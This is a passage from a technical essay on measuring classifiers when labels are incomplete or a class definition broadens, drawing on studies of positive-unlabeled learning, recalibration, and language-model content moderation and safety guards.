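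Thirty-seven papers reported F1 and 19 reported accuracy, but only seven reported recall and five reported precision. Twelve papers used data with genuinely missing labels. Nine of those aimed to pick candidates, such as genes that might cause a disease, for expensive experiments, where false positives waste money. Only four of the nine reported precision. Five of the twelve reported F1 without mentioning that it was an estimate and depends on the labelling being random.

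Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 algorithms on two collections of photographs and two other data sets. They object that many earlier studies used labelled negatives to choose settings or decide when to stop training, although the methods are meant for people who have none. They tried two measures that don't need labelled negatives. Proxy accuracy is 2 × base rate × recall plus the share of cases not flagged. This equals true accuracy plus the base rate, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as true accuracy, but calculating it requires the base rate. Proxy AUC, which compares labelled positives with unlabelled cases, doesn't require the base rate.

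Most algorithms lost little accuracy when the researchers chose settings by proxy accuracy instead of true labels, but Holistic-PU fell from 82% accuracy to 50% on one task, no better than guessing. Proxy AUC is a risky guide to accuracy because it measures how well a classifier ranks examples, not how well its threshold is set. On the same task, VPU reached 85% accuracy with settings chosen by proxy accuracy and 66% with those chosen by proxy AUC.

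No algorithm performed best in every test, and the definition of "positive" affected the ranking. Two of the tests used the same photographs but counted different classes as positive. With settings chosen by proxy accuracy, a corrected version of the algorithm Dist-PU ranked first in one of them, with 87% accuracy. In the other, its accuracy was 73%, and more than half of the alternatives did better.

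The correction deals with what Wang and colleagues call internal label shift, the drop in the share of positives when researchers take the labelled ones out of the pool. If c is the share of positives with a label, the share in the pool falls to

(1 − c) × base rate / (1 − c × base rate).

With c = 25% and a base rate of 4%, positives make up 3.03% of the unlabelled pool, as in Carla's earlier example. Many algorithms assume that the pool still has the original base rate, and their accuracy fell as more positives were labelled, although more labels should help. Putting the labelled positives back into the pool when calculating the loss on unlabelled data solved most of the problem. The unbiased PU method's accuracy rose from 80% to 86% under one definition and from 66% to 77% under the other, but Dist-PU did slightly worse with the correction under the second definition.

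The same mismatch can distort a precision estimate. After 100 positives chosen at random for labelling are removed, B flags about 440 of the other 9,900 messages. Combining that flag rate with a 4% share of positives gives a precision of 74%. The correct share for these 9,900 messages is 3.03%, which gives 56%. B's precision on all 10,000 messages is 63%.

### When nobody has labelled the insults

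Carla's real labels cover every threat and no insult, so the estimators fail. If she puts the 100 threats back into the pool and some kinds of threat are unmistakable, the lowest ratio is about 1%, because the estimate depends on messages that resemble the labelled ones, and only threats do. If she leaves the threats out, the estimate can fall towards zero. Either way, the result is no longer even an upper limit on the share of abusive messages.

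Using this estimate, or the correct 4% from another source, gives the following:

| Precision under the broad definition | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 67.6% | 63.2% |
| Corrected with α = 1%, estimated from the threats | 27.0% | 17.2% |
| Corrected with α = 4%, from another source | 108% | 69.0% |

The figures in the second row equal the two classifiers' precisions under the narrow definition. They look reasonable, so Carla would have no reason to suspect that they measure success at finding threats rather than all abuse. Using the correct share doesn't fix the estimates, because the formula still uses recall on threats in place of recall on all abuse. Carla could tell that something is wrong from A's 108%, since precision can't exceed 100%, but not from B's 69%.

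The other corrections fail for the same reason, which is why classifier A's estimated false-positive rate earlier came out below zero and its AUC was inflated. Claesen and colleagues note that biased labelling also violates the assumption behind their bounds. Proxy accuracy would favour A, just as the estimated error counts did. Allowing for contaminated positives doesn't help, because every labelled message is abusive and β is 1.

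Carla can avoid the problem by reading a random 200 of B's 522 flagged messages. At 30 seconds each, this takes less than two hours and gives B's precision to within about five points, without assuming anything about α or which messages the earlier readers labelled. Estimating α takes longer because most messages are harmless. A random 1,000 messages would contain about 40 abusive ones, giving a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 5%.

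## What a score means after the definition changes

Take 1,000 messages that classifier A scored 0.3, from a stream much larger than the usual 10,000. If classifier A is calibrated for threats, about 300 of them are threats. Suppose another 200 are hostile. Under the broad definition 500 of the 1,000 are positive, but their score is still 0.3. It is too low by 0.2, which is exactly the share of added cases among the messages with that score. The same holds at every score:

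share positive under the broad definition = score + share of added cases at that score.

A classifier calibrated on broad labels has the opposite problem. If it gives these 1,000 messages a score of 0.5, anyone who reads that as the chance of a threat overstates the chance by 0.2, because only 30% are threats. A platform that used these scores and meant to send the police only messages with more than a 40% chance of being threats would send all 1,000.

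Averaged over all messages, the gap equals δ, or 3 percentage points on the platform. The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the same average gap between scores and observed frequencies as in the sepsis study. Broadening the class therefore raises the ECE of a perfectly calibrated threat detector from zero to 3%. The gap can be very large for some messages even though the average is small, because most messages are ordinary and have almost no gap.

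### Multiplying the odds

A standard correction for a change in base rate multiplies the odds of every score by the same factor. Odds are the chance that a case is positive divided by the chance that it is negative, so a score of 0.10 means odds of 1/9. When the base rate goes from 1% to 4%, its odds go from 1/99 to 4/96, so the factor is 4.125. Multiplying 1/9 by 4.125 gives odds of 0.458, which convert back to a score of 0.458/1.458, or 0.31.

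This follows from Bayes' theorem. If a message has odds of 1/9 of being a threat when the base rate has odds of 1/99, its wording must be 11 times as common among threats as among other messages. In the earlier feud example, 4% of messages are threats. If the wording is still 11 times as common among threats, the odds become 11 × 4/96, which is again 0.458.

*Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) credits the formula to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues and says it is popular in credit risk, where banks adjust the probabilities that borrowers will default. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies it to medicine, where developers often train models on data with a far larger share of sick patients than a clinic will see.

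The correction assumes that positives and negatives each look the same as before and only their proportions change, which researchers call label shift. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), a paper on estimating the new base rate, states this premise as "no concept drift". The assumption is reasonable for a feud or an epidemic, since flu causes much the same symptoms in a bad winter as in a mild one.

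Broadening the definition moves insults from the negatives to the positives, so the premise that both classes look as they did before no longer holds. The premise can't hold for any useful classifier if the messages stay the same. If both classes looked as they did before, a set with four times as many positives would have to contain different messages.

### Confident cases go up, added cases stay low

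Suppose a simplified version of classifier A gives only three scores, all calibrated for threats, and flags the messages with the upper two:

| Score | Messages | Threats | Hostile | Share positive, broad definition | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 96 | 60 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 20 | 120 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 0.002 | 9,704 | 20 | 180 | 0.021 | 0.008 |

The top group gained no positives, so its old score was still right and the correction makes it wrong. The middle group is now mostly insults, and its corrected score is less than half what it should be. The corrected scores add up to about 229 positives, but there are 400. Yet the ECE falls from 3.0% to 2.2%, so a platform that looked only at the ECE would conclude that the correction had helped.

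This mistake generally makes the total too low. The correction multiplies a score of 0.01 by four, but a score of 0.625 by only 1.4. If the old scores were calibrated and the messages are the same, the corrected scores add up to too few positives unless every message has the same score.

The correction is wrong even if the added cases look exactly like the core cases. There would then be three added cases for every core case at each score, so a score of 0.10 should become 0.40, not 0.31. Positive-unlabeled learning makes the same adjustment by dividing the score by 0.25.

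Tasche proves that label shift leaves the AUC unchanged, so comparing the AUC before and after the class broadens is another way to check for it. With the values assumed earlier, classifier A's AUC falls from 0.965 to 0.88, which rules out label shift.

Knowing the new base rate isn't enough to choose a different formula, either. Tasche compared eight methods on an artificial example in which the base rate rises from 1% to 5% and the mix of cases also changes. The average score was 5% or very nearly 5% for seven methods, and 6% for the label-shift correction. But those seven methods gave individual cases different scores. If their scores were right, the AUC would be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the method. Tasche favours methods that keep the AUC at its original value, here 0.80, because they give suitably cautious results for banks. Keeping the AUC fixed is no safer for a broader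 definition, since broadening usually changes the AUC.

Flores and colleagues propose averaging the classifier's performance over a range of values when the base rate is uncertain. Experts set the range by naming the lowest and highest plausible rates. This method also assumes label shift. A range from 1% to 4% would account for feuds of different sizes on the platform, but not for a rule that counts insults.

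### Recalibrating on new labels

The platform can avoid these assumptions by labelling a sample of messages under the broad definition and adjusting the scores to match the labels. If readers label 100 messages that scored 0.10, they should find about 70 positives, give or take nine.

The simplest adjustment, intercept-only recalibration, still multiplies all the odds by one number, but that number is set so that the scores add up to the right total. In the three-score example it is about 10.3, and the scores become 0.94, 0.53 and 0.02. The average is now right, but the top score is even further off than before.

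A more flexible method, isotonic regression, finds the best-fitting scores that never decrease as the old score increases. The top group should now rank below the middle one, but the method can't reverse their order, so it gives both groups the same score of 0.68 (200 positives among 296 messages). The scores are calibrated again, but they no longer distinguish messages with a 62.5% chance of being positive from those with a 70% chance.

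The platform could drop the rule and swap the two groups, but that would not help with the 180 hostile messages in the bottom group, which have the same score as 9,504 ordinary ones. The right score for all of them is 0.02, and the platform can't flag the hostile messages without flagging the whole group. Recalibration can correct the level of the scores, but in general the platform has to retrain the classifier to put the messages in the right order.

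In *WHO cardiovascular disease risk prediction model performance in 10 regions, China*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested a World Health Organization model of heart disease and stroke on 412,225 people. They recalibrated it in each region under two definitions of the outcome, which gave 42,919 and 45,200 cases among women. Predicted and observed risks then agreed closely under both definitions. Recalibration barely changed how well the model ranked people within a region. Across all regions together, however, its ranking of women improved from 0.674 to 0.749 on a measure similar to the AUC, because recalibrating each region separately makes the predictions depend on where a person lives. A platform might see a similar improvement from recalibrating scores separately for private messages and public comments, if insults are more common in one of them.

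A single shift works much better when the definition stays the same. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016, when the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, and an intercept-only shift removed most of the calibration error. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on a heart complication of Kawasaki disease, uses the same shift between two hospitals where 2.4% and 9.7% of the patients had the complication.

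Shoeibi and colleagues also tested whether their checks would detect a change in what the labels meant. They altered 1.5%, 4.6% or 9.2% of the 2016 labels using a rule based on borrowers' debts and credit scores, and the checks responded only to the larger changes. The platform's new definition changes 3% of labels, so checks like these might miss it.

Flores and colleagues point out that a decision at a given threshold requires only that cases scored above it really are more likely than the threshold to be positive, and cases scored below it less likely. In the three-score example, a platform with a threshold of 0.25 would make the right decisions even with the flawed base-rate correction, because 0.31 and 0.70 are both above 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, it would wrongly ignore the 200 messages in the middle group.

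### How well calibrated are moderation models?

Many moderation models have unreliable scores even before the definition changes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guards (models built to detect harmful content) on seven existing benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful. The general-purpose models were fairly small open models, well behind the strongest current ones. All six were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 12.6% and 36.8%.

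This ECE compares a model's confidence in its answer with how often the answer is right, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence that a text is harmless. It may not show whether a model wrongly flags harmless texts or misses harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones, because it flagged 85% of the harmless texts. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest overall errors, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful texts.

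Hu then applied temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one number per model. This cut the ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its earlier value without changing any decision or the order of the confidence values. It would work poorly as a correction for a broader definition, because broadening never makes a calibrated score too high, and temperature scaling lowers high scores as well as raising low ones. For example, a temperature of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.1 into 0.25.

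A classifier that is well calibrated on Hu's balanced texts would need its scores corrected for a platform where harm is rare. If a score of 0.9 is right when half the texts are harmful, it should be 0.27 at a base rate of 4% and 0.08 at 1%. Multiplying the odds is the appropriate correction here, as long as the platform uses the benchmark's definition and receives similar texts.

The guards were better calibrated on average, but one of them, ShieldGemma, resembles a narrow classifier graded under a broad definition. Its policy covers only four types of harm, while BeaverTails, one of the seven benchmarks, has 14. ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful texts overall and had the highest ECE of the four guards, 17.8%. The mismatch probably explains part of these results, but measuring how much would require ShieldGemma's calibration on its four types of harm alone.

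Other recent work also finds that accurate guards can have unreliable scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces a guard with an average ECE of 8.75% and reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, had less reliable confidence. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. A guard that reasons before answering scored 99.8% of cases at practically zero or one. After a redefinition, new labels could correct those two values, but there would be almost no scores between them at which to set a new threshold.

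*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeating calibration whenever the labelling rules change, even if the new wording is only meant to be clearer. It also advises storing the threshold and grader version with every reviewed sample. A platform that did this could tell whether a jump in positives came from its users, its model or its own rules.

### Calibration before and after a redefinition

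None of these moderation studies measures the same model's calibration before and after a redefinition. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, tested three models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 302,670 people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. They evaluated each model under its own definition of a cardiovascular event and under the other two models' definitions.

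Of the three definitions, the one used by SCORE2, a European model, counts the fewest cases, and the one used by QRISK3, a British model, counts the most. Among women, 1.55% had an event under SCORE2's definition and 4.24% under QRISK3's. SCORE2 slightly overestimated risk under its own definition and, as expected with a broader one, underestimated it under QRISK3's. On the lines Kastrati and colleagues fitted for women, a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to an observed risk of 3.2% under SCORE2's definition and 6.9% under QRISK3's. At a predicted risk of 10%, the observed risks were 5.3% and 10.3%. The gap between the definitions grows with the score, so the added cases were more common among people the model already considered at high risk.

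Changing the definition sometimes improved calibration. PREVENT, the American model, overestimated risk under its own definition and was best calibrated under QRISK3's. Biobank volunteers tend to be healthier than the general population, so PREVENT's predictions were too high for them. QRISK3's definition counts more events, which brought the observed risks closer to those predictions. The sepsis model's calibration error was lowest under its most inclusive definition for the same reason.

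This still doesn't isolate the effect of broadening, because the three definitions cover different mixtures of conditions and may not be nested. Similar data may be fairly easy to find in medicine. The review *External validation of multivariable prediction models* included 45 studies that only tested existing models, and 17 of them deliberately defined the outcome differently from the original.

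For moderation, someone could run the test with texts that Hu left out. One of the benchmarks, ToxiGen, has human ratings of toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu counted 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and excluded the 3s. Someone could score the 3s with the same models and count them first as harmless, then as harmful. This would give two nested definitions and show how many added cases there are at each model score.

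## Language models that apply a written definition

To go from flagging only threats to flagging threats and hostile messages, the platform had to relabel its data and train classifier B. With a language model, it could write "flag threats" in the prompt and later change that to "flag threats and hostile messages". The new classifier would need no training and would be ready in a minute.

Such a model resembles classifier B more than classifier A, because its flags change with the definition. Separating the two effects again takes all four combinations of prompt and grading definition. It is also unclear how much the flags will change, because the model may apply the meaning of "threat" it learned in training instead of the definition in the prompt.

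### Same texts, different definitions

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (November 2026) tests how models label the same texts under competing definitions. The researchers took 25 definitions from published codebooks and studies, five for protest and four each for assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. Three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) labelled every text INCLUDE, EXCLUDE or, if it lacked a fact the definition requires, such as the size of a crowd, INDETERMINATE.

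Some labels change when a prompt is reworded, even if the rule stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased seven of the definitions, twice each, without altering their rules. The table gives the average share of texts on which two sets of labels disagreed, as a range across the three models.

| Concept | Two competing definitions | Two wordings of one definition |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
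| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |

For every concept and every model, a new definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as a paraphrase did, so the models' labels do depend on the written rule.

The two largest figures, 61.0% and 22.2%, are mostly due to how the texts were batched. Sonnet received its texts in batches of up to 50, and on fake news it tended to give a whole batch the same label. When it labelled one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. Without Sonnet's fake-news results, the highest figures are 53.7% for definitions and 15.2% for paraphrases.

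The low figures for hate speech are also misleading, because no definition made more than 3.3% of those texts positive, which left little room for disagreement. Gemma's share of positives still varied ninefold, from 0.3% to 2.8%.

For protest, the choice of definition changed the count enormously. These are the shares of the same 3,249 texts that each model labelled as protests:

| Source of the definition | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
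|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive | 9.1% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| Mass Mobilization Protest Data | 11.4% | 9.0% | 12.3% |
| Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED) | 29.7% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2024 | 61.3% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Crowd Counting Consortium, 2021 | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |

A researcher would count about 180 protests at one extreme and about 2,340 at the other. The definition matters more than the model here. Each model's share varies by about 60 percentage points across definitions, while the models differ by at most 32 points under any one definition. One text describes about a dozen people outside a high school who want a school board member to resign. All three models labelled it a protest under ACLED's definition, which requires three participants, but not under Mass Mobilization's, which requires 50, and they cited the minimum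 of 50.

The handling of undecided texts can affect the positive rate as much as the definition does. Under the strictest definition of protest, Gemma labelled 9.1% of the texts positive and 63.2% INDETERMINATE. Someone who needs a yes or a no for every text could report a positive rate anywhere from 9.1% to 72.3%, depending on how they count the undecided ones.

The disagreement would probably be smaller on ordinary news, because the researchers deliberately included borderline texts on protest and assassination, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism. They checked only whether the labels changed, not whether they were correct.

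### When strict positives drop out

The two Crowd Counting definitions are successive editions of one codebook. The 2024 edition no longer counts labour strikes or the pickets of striking workers, so the 2021 definition is broader. Gemma labelled 264 texts positive only under the 2021 edition and 10 positive only under the 2024 edition. The corresponding numbers were 284 and 8 for Qwen, and 309 and 14 for Sonnet. For each model, at least 95% of the changes were in the direction expected from the difference in definitions.

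Under the stricter 2024 edition, Sonnet moved a net 295 texts from positive to negative, but its share of positives fell by only 1.7 percentage points, or about 55 texts. A net 240 or so texts must therefore have moved from INDETERMINATE to INCLUDE, although a stricter rule should not make an undecided text positive. If the comparison is reversed, so that the definition broadens from the 2024 edition to the 2021 edition, at least 11% of the texts that were positive under the 2024 edition would stop being positive.

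The assassination definitions described earlier provide the clearest test of nesting. Under the looser definition, a model rejected 4.5 to 9.6% of the texts that it accepted under the stricter one.

These lapses look more like noise than a failure to understand the rule. When the researchers asked about the rules without giving any text to label, each model answered at least 48 of 50 questions on protest and assassination correctly. On the assassination texts, paraphrasing alone changed 12 to 15% of the labels, and rerunning the same prompt on Sonnet changed 12.2%.

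Noise of this size still affects the identities derived earlier for a fixed set of flags, because they assume that every core case stays positive. Suppose the platform uses a language model to produce the reference labels for classifier A, and 10 of the 100 threats drop out when the definition is broadened. If A had flagged 8 of them, then

new precision = old precision + (flagged added cases − flagged dropped cases) / flags.

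A's precision becomes (80 + 120 − 8)/296, or 64.9%, compared with 67.6% if no threats had dropped out. Its recall becomes 192/390, or 49.2%, instead of 50%. The errors are small because the broadening added 300 messages. If it had added only 10, of which A flagged 4, precision would have fallen from 27.0% to 25.7%, which cannot happen when the broader class keeps all its original members and the flags are fixed. The identities are least reliable when the broadening is small, because a few dropped cases can outweigh the added ones.

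The platform can restore the nesting by running both prompts and counting a message as positive under the broad definition if the model labels it positive under either one. This also keeps the false positives from both prompts. The platform can instead ask about threats and hostility separately and combine the answers, but then the model must be able to distinguish the two questions.

### One merged label, several criteria

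Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested that ability with three criteria that moderation policies often mix: offensive language on the surface, harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. A user who asks how to kill someone and get away with it shows harmful intent but gives no instructions, so the request is unsafe under the second criterion and safe under the third.

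Four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) first labelled four existing data sets in which all kinds of harm count as "unsafe". Their accuracy ranged from 64% to 94% and their recall from 75% to 99%. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models one criterion at a time and looked at pairs of answers about the same text, counting a pair as correct only if both answers were correct.

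The table shows the results for intent and instructions, as ranges across the four models. Answering by coin flip would score 25% in either column, and a model that always gave the same answer to both questions would score 0% in the last column.

| Data set | Criteria give the same label | Criteria give different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 74–99% | 25–31% |
| X-Sensitive | 65–98% | 22–39% |
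| OpenAI Moderation | 71–91% | 24–53% |
| ToxicChat | 24–59% | 6–17% |

When the two criteria disagree, the models often do no better than chance. In the example about killing someone, Llama labelled the text unsafe under both criteria.

Results are more mixed for pairs that involve offensive language. For language and intent on Civil Comments, GPT-5.2 got 74% of the pairs right when the labels differed but only 46% when they matched. The models flag too many texts for offensive language, which can raise their scores on different-label pairs. A model that always answered "unsafe" for language and "safe" for intent would get every pair with those labels right and every same-label pair wrong, so both scores are needed to judge a model.

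The reference labels are approximate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each text on six features, then used fixed rules to turn the scores into labels. On 200 texts, these labels agreed with the majority of five human annotators 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions. If errors in the two labels are independent, both labels in a pair are right about 82% of the time, so wrong reference labels can't explain the models' scores of 6 to 53%. Newer models may well do better than these four.

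The result suggests that a good score on a broad class is weak evidence that a model can apply a narrower one. A model that flags every unpleasant message would do well at finding "threats or hostile messages". If the platform later went back to threats alone, the model might keep flagging insults, a problem its earlier scores would not have shown.

### The name of the category

A model may also rely on the name of a category instead of its definition. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (October 2026), Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram studied small models that choose among options supplied by the user, each with a short name and a written definition. The models return a probability for each option. The table shows the accuracy of two such models, LAYA and VON, on three standard classification tasks.

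| What the model receives | LAYA | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Real names and definitions | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Real names without definitions | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| Definitions under the names A, B and so on | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Neither | 56.9% | 51.0% |
| Definitions under the wrong names | 13.6% | 85.1% |

LAYA can use the definitions, since it reaches 79.7% when given only those. But when it also has the names, removing the definitions makes no real difference, and when a name and definition conflict, it nearly always follows the name. The names don't affect VON's choice because its software passes only the definitions to the model and uses the names to report the answer.

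Azizi and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing that one step in both systems. When they removed the option names from LAYA's input, its accuracy was 80.7% whatever the options were called. When they added the names to VON's input, its accuracy under wrong names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%.

They also built a test in which only the definition contains the rule. The model reads a support ticket and decides whether to escalate it, for example because the customer has a certain plan and wants a refund. LAYA was right 74.2% of the time when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were called A and B. The same change raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, from 78.9% to 90.9%. The largest language model they tested had 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in the much larger models that many platforms use.

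None of these experiments tested a broadened class under its old name, but a platform would naturally keep the name. If it added hostile messages to its definition of "threat", a model like LAYA would probably still find threats and miss insults. Its figures would then resemble classifier A's, even though the prompt contained the new definition. Neutral names avoid this problem, but they reduce accuracy somewhat when the real names are informative. The study of protests and assassinations used the options INCLUDE, EXCLUDE and INDETERMINATE, which may be one reason the definitions had such a large effect there.

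The platform can quickly check, without labelled data, whether the names of the options influence the decision. It can send the same messages twice, changing only the names, and see whether the probabilities change.

### A policy change on 10,000 posts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, tested moderation before and after a change of policy. They collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Twenty expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. A revised policy with four exemption rules then changed the labels of 10,000 posts, while their content stayed the same.

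Their own method, CaseLaw, stores earlier decisions and compares each new post with the 16 most similar ones. Each stored case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label. To apply a new policy, the platform relabels the stored cases without changing the models. The precision and recall in the table are averages that weight the four risk levels equally.

| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
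|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 49.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Prompt with a fixed library of examples | 64.9% | 54.1% | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned, with retrieved examples) | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama Guard (a general safety model) | 58.8% | 50.3% | 58.8% | 50.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |

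The other methods lost about as much accuracy as they would have if they had ignored the new policy. A method that kept all its old answers would lose its correct answers on the fifth of posts that were relabelled, and gain a few where an old mistake matched the new label. Its accuracy would fall from 77% to about 63%, or from 65% to about 54%. These estimates are rough because they treat the relabelled posts as typical and the four levels as equally common. Only the model with the policy in its prompt did noticeably better than estimated, scoring about 46% when the estimate was 43%, and it had the lowest scores to begin with.

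CaseLaw avoids retraining, but its advantage depends on people relabelling the stored cases. If a fifth of the labels in its library of 40,000 cases changed, the new policy required about 8,000 corrections. Lu and colleagues also tested their own system on their own data. Exemptions usually make a policy narrower. For a broader policy, someone would have to find the insults in the library and change their labels from safe to positive, the same work the platform did to train classifier B.

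### Rules or examples

A platform can also explain its policy to a language model by showing it past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. They used 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labelled them by hand under Bluesky's rules.

Adding detailed written rules to short descriptions of each category roughly halved how often models flagged posts in a set of 1,000 random posts, which brought their labels closer to the human labels. The best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

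Examples could do as well, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers chose them. In one version, the model saw the ten most typical posts for each category. In another, it saw the ten past violations in each category that most resembled the post under review. Both versions also included ten safe posts. People considered 2.4% of the random posts unsafe, while some models flagged far more:

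| Model | Flagged with typical examples | Flagged with the most similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 28.1% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 | 23.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-VL (reasoning version) | 20.9% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.8% | 33.2% |

With similar examples, a harmless post that contains a swear word appears next to ten rude posts that also contain one. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that several models then match superficial features of the text or image. False alarms for the category "rude" support this, more than doubling across all the models from 523 to 1,247. Gemini 3.5 was an exception and never flagged more than 6% of the random posts.

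A platform that adds a few insults to its prompt to illustrate a broader definition may broaden the class much more than it intended. It could detect this from the flag rate on a random sample, but not from the written definition.

### Safety models with a changeable policy

Many platforms use smaller models built for safety, and these can be harder to adapt to a new definition. Llama Guard 4 normally applies its own list of harms. When Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy instead, its recall on the random posts rose from 42% to 50% and its precision from 9% to 16%. Under the same policy, the general-purpose model Llama 4 had a recall of 83% and a precision of 30%.

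*Shieldstral* (2026) presents a safety model designed to avoid this problem. The model answers a yes-or-no question that the user writes, such as whether a text promotes violence. Its training data paired the same text with a question about a harm it contains and another about a closely related harm it doesn't contain. The model reached an F1 of 0.913 on its developers' test of unfamiliar categories. On random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.13, because the model flagged 34% of all posts, though it caught 96% of the unsafe ones.

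Most of that gap comes from the difference in base rates. The developers' test contains matched pairs, so positives are common, while only 2.4% of the Bluesky posts are unsafe. On Bluesky, the model flagged about 33% of the harmless posts. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 would be about 0.84 if half the posts were unsafe.

Asking more questions probably also increases false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues asked Shieldstral ten questions about each post, one for each category, and flagged the post if any answer was yes. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of harmless posts, and the mistakes were independent, the ten questions together would wrongly flag 34%. Each category added to a merged "unsafe" class adds false alarms, even if the model is accurate on each category.

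*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this trade-off. Its small safety model judges a text overall and checks it for 14 kinds of harm. Flagging prompts that either step marks as harmful raised the model's F1 from 95.8% to 99.0% on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, but lowered it from 73.0% to 69.0% on OpenAI's moderation data, which has more borderline cases.

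### Errors that may not be errors

When Zaratiana and colleagues read some of GLiGuard's mistakes, they found that a substantial share came from questionable reference labels. One supposed false alarm was "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", which the benchmark labels safe. The supposed misses included a question about how to "wipe out the competition" and the remark "Are you doing well today?", which came from a longer conversation that someone had judged unsafe as a whole.

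Some of these are plain labelling errors, and others depend on the definition. For example, the benchmark counts some people's accounts of their own injuries as unsafe, and GLiGuard doesn't. A platform that wants to find such accounts should count these as misses, while one that wants to find only requests for harmful help should not. As with Ana and Ben, rereading the text can't settle whether these are errors until the platform decides what it wants to find.

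Zaratiana and colleagues give no percentages, and they were judging their own model. Their method also favours the model, because when people recheck only the cases where a model and the labels disagree, every label they change turns an error into a success, and the score can only rise. Suppose the platform rereads classifier A's 216 false alarms and decides that 20 are threats. Its precision rises from 27.0% to 33.8%. But if the platform also rereads the 80 true positives and finds that 10 are not threats, precision is 30.4%. A fair check must also include a sample of the cases where the model and the labels agree.

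Majumdar and colleagues judged that 16% of the 1,000 posts Bluesky had moderated were safe. Their two annotators initially disagreed about 163 of these posts, compared with 31 of the 1,000 random ones. Most of the disagreements were over rudeness, intolerance and threats, which are also the categories where a reader's standard could most easily drift over a long project.

Disputed labels can also affect a model during training. *Shieldstral* removed training examples whenever another language model's label differed from the original. This removes many mislabeled examples, but it can also remove correctly labeled ones from a data set whose definition of harm differs from the one that model applies.

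### What a trigger rate reveals

When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The share of requests that trigger such a safeguard is its flag rate. Companies that run filters on a live service often know this rate but seldom know how many of the flagged requests were harmful, so the rate gives only limited information about false positives.

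Suppose a filter triggers on 2% of requests. If misuse is rare, at most about 2% of harmless requests can have triggered it, so most users will seldom notice it. But the share of triggers that are false alarms also depends on how common misuse is. If one request in 1,000 is misuse, at least 95% of the triggers are false alarms, even if the filter catches every case, whereas if one in 50 is misuse, there may be no false alarms at all.

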